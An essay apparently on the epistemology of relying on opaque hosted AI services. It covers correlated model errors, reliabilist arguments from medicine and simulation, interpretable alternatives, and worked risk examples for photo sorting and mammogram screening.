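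Asking several models and taking the majority answer is a common precaution. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they outvoted those that were right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is very weak evidence for the paper's view that the group "knows" the answers, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guesses would be correct 98.7% of the time.

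Averaging forecasts runs into the same difficulty. If *n* forecasts have errors of equal variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average's error is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. At that correlation, averaging three forecasts with equal error variance would remove only 15% of that variance, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

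The correlation probably overstates how much the models share a flaw. If an event with a 30% chance happens, every good forecaster's estimate will be too low when scored against the outcome, so forecasters who all knew the exact odds would have perfectly correlated errors. The paper compares its result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research that may have used easier or harder questions.

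Firms that download the same open-weight model can also fail together, but they update at different times, and some never do, so a bad new version reaches them gradually. A faulty change to a hosted service can affect all its customers on the same day, including any that rely on each other as backups.

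## Is it ever reasonable to rely on a service whose workings are unknown?

It can be reasonable if the user has good evidence that the service is accurate and will stay accurate. Philosophers who defend this kind of reliance use a short argument:

1. A method is trustworthy if it is reliable, meaning that it gives right answers often enough for the purpose.
2. Testing can show that a method is reliable.
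3. Someone with good test results can therefore trust the method without understanding it.

Some critics think trust requires more than reliability. Durán, a philosopher of computing, surveys the dispute over what this "extra factor" might be. Other critics doubt that testing a service can justify relying on it, because a test covers past answers and the user has to rely on the next one.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

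In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models in medicine by pointing out how little doctors know about how their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century and are still unsure how it works.

Good explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an operation that removes as much tissue as possible, because they believed it made breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. London concluded that in medicine, test results are often more dependable than the theories meant to explain them, so rejecting an accurate model because it is opaque can lead to deaths.

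London wanted to restrict each model to tasks on which tests had shown it to be accurate, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and to keep checking it in use. He did not recommend trusting a model just because it had a high score. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes the reasoning as an argument from consistency, in which models should meet the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions.

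### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this view to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

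Goldman's version doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek change this by requiring people who depend on a particular check to have reasons for thinking that the check itself works. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* similarly holds that people with a stake in a computed result cannot assume it is correct when an error could have serious moral or legal consequences.

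Durán and Formanek list four indicators of reliability for simulations, and Durán has since extended the framework to a broader range of algorithms. A customer of a hosted service can use each indicator only in part.

| Indicator | What it involves | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program carries out its mathematical model correctly, and that the results match measurements | Compare answers with known outcomes, but not check the program |
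| Robustness analysis | Seeing whether models built in different ways agree | Send the same inputs to competing services, which may share errors |
| History of successes and failures | Knowing how well the techniques behind the model have worked before | Keep a record of the service's answers, without knowing the techniques |
| Expert knowledge | Asking specialists whether the assumptions are sound and the results plausible | Ask about the results, but not about hidden assumptions |

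The indicators differ in strength. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own, though it matters more in fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce. Their example of robustness is two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would catch the disease, so their agreement was better evidence about the epidemic's timing than about its size.

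### Could a simpler model do the job?

London's argument matters most when users have to choose between an accurate model and one they can understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that this trade-off always exists. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, she finds that simple models often do as well as complex ones. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped much more, because they exposed problems in the data that the team could correct.

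Errors in an opaque model can also go unnoticed. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. Such a model can do well at one hospital and fail at another with different equipment.

The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues studied a case that is harder for a reliabilist. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This matched the hospital records, because asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger.

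London replied that the network had correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. He was right about the network, but the asthma rule would have raised its score on an ordinary accuracy test using old records. Someone who could read the rule would have had a better chance of noticing the danger.

Rudin considers banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter ban, under which an organisation using an opaque model must prove that no comparable interpretable model exists. That would be hard to prove, so the reporting rule seems more practical.

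Her objection applies much better to risk scores than to hosted services in general. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks some interpretability is possible there without losing accuracy. Nobody has built a language model that matches today's best and whose workings a person can follow. Interpretable models also take time and expertise that many customers lack. Still, a lender or court considering a secret score should first find out whether a short public formula would work as well.

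### Old results and new conditions

A drug that worked in a trial will probably work on similar patients elsewhere. Grote argues that a model's accuracy transfers less well, because it can fall when a hospital labels its data differently, treats other kinds of patients or uses another camera. He cites a 2021 study of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many were accurate in tests but relied on irrelevant details, such as text on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

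A reliabilist can answer that the hospital should test the model again in the new setting. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere, but transparency can help a user decide when to test. A hospital that knows its model relies on text in the image has an obvious reason to retest after buying a new X-ray machine. Without that knowledge, it might think the purchase is irrelevant.

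Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that any conclusion drawn from experience could be wrong, even in purely human science. He suggests that demanding full transparency from AI may therefore be asking too much. This is a good answer to anyone who wants certainty, but users still need a rough estimate of the remaining risk, which a test from a different setting may not provide.

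### Do people owe others a reason?

Even if a lender could prove that its score is right 95% of the time, a rejected applicant might object that she can't challenge the decision or improve her chances without knowing the reason for it. On this view, people who make decisions about others owe them reasons as well as accuracy.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, accept that tests can in principle show a model to be accurate and fair even if nobody knows how it works. They treat accountability, legitimacy and informed consent as separate concerns, which proof of accuracy cannot settle by itself. Other philosophers dispute those concerns, and Lim and colleagues don't try to resolve them.

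Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, doubts that such aims require interpretability. Grote groups her with those who think opacity is a problem only when it gets in the way of some purpose. A lender worried about discrimination, for example, could compare error rates between groups without inspecting the model. A formula that an expert can follow might also not help a loan applicant. But the applicant does need to know which facts decided her case, and the lender can't be sure of giving her the right ones if the provider keeps its method secret.

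#### What doctors lose

Lim and colleagues focus on how transparency can help doctors. In one of their examples, a doctor favours one treatment and a model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it and learns of a genetic disposition she had overlooked. She can then change her mind for a reason and use what she learned with other patients.

A clinician who disagrees with an opaque model can follow her own judgement, although the model is more often right, or give up that judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues think that giving it up may compromise her integrity to some degree and make it harder for her to account for the treatment.

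Suppose, with invented figures, that exactly one of the two treatments is right, that the doctor picks it 80% of the time and the model 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 26% of cases:

0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.26.

The model is right in 18 of those 26 percentage points, or 69% of the disagreements. A doctor who always defers to it is right 90% of the time. If seeing the model's reasons let her settle every disagreement correctly, she would be right 98% of the time, missing only the cases that both get wrong. If the reasons only made her overconfident in her own view, her accuracy could fall back towards 80%.

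Lim and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance on automated systems, though the effect depended on the task and the type of explanation. The review of medical education mentioned above found no consistent benefit. Lim and colleagues present transparency as one advantage to weigh against others, including accuracy, and not as a condition for using a model.

Some writers are wary of systems that invent a justification after the fact, comparing them to a skilled speaker whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* is more favourable to after-the-fact explanations that approximate how a model works, arguing that they can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate and help doctors justify their decisions. A hospital could test the accuracy claim by measuring how accurate its doctors' decisions are with and without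 the explanations.

### Four conditions on a track record

Even under the reliabilist argument, a service's past accuracy supports relying on its next answer only if the service has not changed since the user tested it, the new case resembles the tested cases, someone measured the results honestly, and failures become known.

#### The service is still the same

Goldman illustrated reliabilism with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today and "remains at your disposal", the next cup will probably be good too. A hosted service may not remain at the user's disposal in this sense, because the provider can change it or answer with a different model.

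Suppose a user's tests suggest an error rate of 2%, but there is a 10% chance that the service has since changed in a way that would raise it to 12%. The expected error rate is then

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%.

A provider could restore much of the record's value by keeping the version fixed, including its hidden instructions and filters, and giving notice before any change. The user can check for unannounced changes with a reference set and, if the provider supports it, hardware attestation.

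#### The new cases are like the old ones

A model may do badly on unfamiliar cases whoever runs it, but hosting makes this problem harder to manage. A user who doesn't know what was in the training data can't easily tell which cases will be unfamiliar to the model. People can also easily start using a general-purpose service for tasks they haven't tested. A shop might test a language model on refund requests, then find six months later that its staff are asking it about employment law. The refund tests would be little help in judging those answers.

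The remedy is to test the service on a sample of current work, and to test it again whenever the customers, equipment or task changes. Providers could help by publishing a list of the tasks and populations on which they have tested the service, similar to a drug label. A person would handle anything not listed until the user had tested the service on it.

#### Someone measured the results honestly

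A provider wants its service to look good and can choose which results to advertise. Suppose a service is right 90% of the time, and the provider tests it on ten random sets of 100 cases. The best of the ten scores will be about 94% on average. The provider could advertise that score without inventing any data.

Rudin adds that companies selling opaque models are not necessarily responsible for the quality of individual predictions, which weakens their incentive to be careful. Users can avoid most of this problem by testing the service themselves or paying an independent tester. Whoever runs the test should choose the cases and the measure of success before seeing any answers, and mix the cases in with ordinary requests so that the provider can't treat them differently.

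#### Failures come to light

A record without known failures is weak evidence that a service is reliable if nobody would have noticed the failures. In the earlier example of a rare condition, the service caught 18 of the 20 people who had it. A clinic that follows up only the alarms would never learn about the other two. If the service then got worse and caught only 9 of the 20, the clinic would see fewer alarms and might conclude that fewer people were ill.

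Checking a random sample of the people the service cleared would help find missed cases, though the sample would have to be large if the condition is rare. A customer of a hosted service may also never hear about failures that other customers experience. But a provider that collected and published reports from all its customers could reveal rare failures that no single customer would recognise. Users could make such reporting a condition of the contract.

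### Drugs, experts and sealed instruments

London's comparison with drugs holds only if the pill sold contains the same compound as the pill tested. If a manufacturer could change the formula and keep the name, doctors would have little reason to rely on the old trial. Users of a hosted service without fixed versions likewise have little reason to rely on past tests of it.

The comparison with drugs is unfair to hosted services in two ways. Many updates improve the service, whereas a random change to a drug would more likely do harm. A firm with a good reference set can also test a new version in an afternoon, while a drug trial can take years.

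People also rely on human experts without being able to follow their reasoning, and may trust them more than they should. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that health professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods. A service is also much easier to test on 1,000 cases than a surgeon is.

A patient can question a surgeon, who can lose her licence and, unlike a hosted model, can't be replaced overnight without the patient noticing. We trust experts partly because they are answerable for what they say. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, argues that opaque AI challenges the usual philosophical account of science as a network of people who trust one another. A hosted service can't be answerable in this way. The company behind it can accept legal responsibility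 for errors, but if its contract disclaims them all, the user doesn't have that protection either.

A sealed instrument, such as a kitchen scale, is easier to check than a hosted model. Its owner can test it with a known weight without knowing what is inside. Grote similarly notes that few clinicians could explain how an ultrasound machine works. However, engineers understand these instruments and can predict the conditions in which they will fail. A scale that is right at 1 kg and at 2 kg will probably be close at 1.5 kg, whereas a trivial change to the input can alter a learned model's answer. The provider can also change a hosted service at any time, while no one, including the maker, can alter a scale that stays sealed.

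### Two users

Whether reliance is reasonable also depends on what happens when the service is wrong. The expected harm per case is roughly

*e* × (1 − *c*) × *L*,

where *e* is the error rate, *c* is the share of errors that someone catches in time and *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches. A user who doesn't know how a service works is usually unsure about *e*. That uncertainty matters little if *L* is small or *c* is close to 1.

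A woman who uses a hosted service to sort 10,000 holiday photographs into albums would be wasting her time if she tested it first. If it misplaces 5% of them and each mistake takes 20 seconds to fix, she spends an average of one second per photograph on corrections, compared with perhaps five seconds to sort each one by hand. The service would still save her time if an unannounced change doubled the error rate. She can see the mistakes and move the pictures back herself, and she doesn't have to explain the albums to anyone.

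The risk is greater if she lets the same service delete the pictures it classifies as blurred. A mistake could destroy the only photograph of a relative, so she should keep a copy or check the pictures before they are deleted. Uploading the photographs is also hard to undo, and more accurate sorting would not reduce that risk.

A hospital that screens patients needs much more evidence. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* reports that Massachusetts General Hospital runs all of its 50,000 screening mammograms a year through a deep-learning model and gives the results to the radiologist. Suppose a hospital of that size used a hosted service to do this, and 250 of the women had cancer. A service that caught 90% of the cancers would miss 25. If an update reduced that to 80%, it would miss 50, yet its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points.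 Many of the missed cancers might not be found for a year or more.

An independent check would reduce the damage. If radiologists also read every image and caught 80% of the cancers, and their misses were unrelated to the service's, 5 cancers would go undetected before the update and 10 after it. In practice the numbers would be higher, because some tumours are hard for anyone to see. The radiologists would also have to record their own opinion before looking at the service's, or they might repeat its mistakes. If no one else read the images the service cleared, all 50 cancers it missed after the update would go undetected.

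For that second use, relying on the provider's accuracy figure alone would be unreasonable. The hospital would need a version of the service that doesn't change, a test on its own patients that includes enough cancers, regular checks of the images the service had cleared, and a way to stop using it quickly. It would also need to be able to tell a patient what part the service played in her care.

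A clinic with no radiologist may have no other way to screen women. In that case, a service that misses one cancer in five could still do more good than harm, as long as the clinic can follow up positive results and does not send too many healthy women for biopsies. The clinic would still have to tell women with a clear result about the miss rate, so that they don't ignore a lump they find later.
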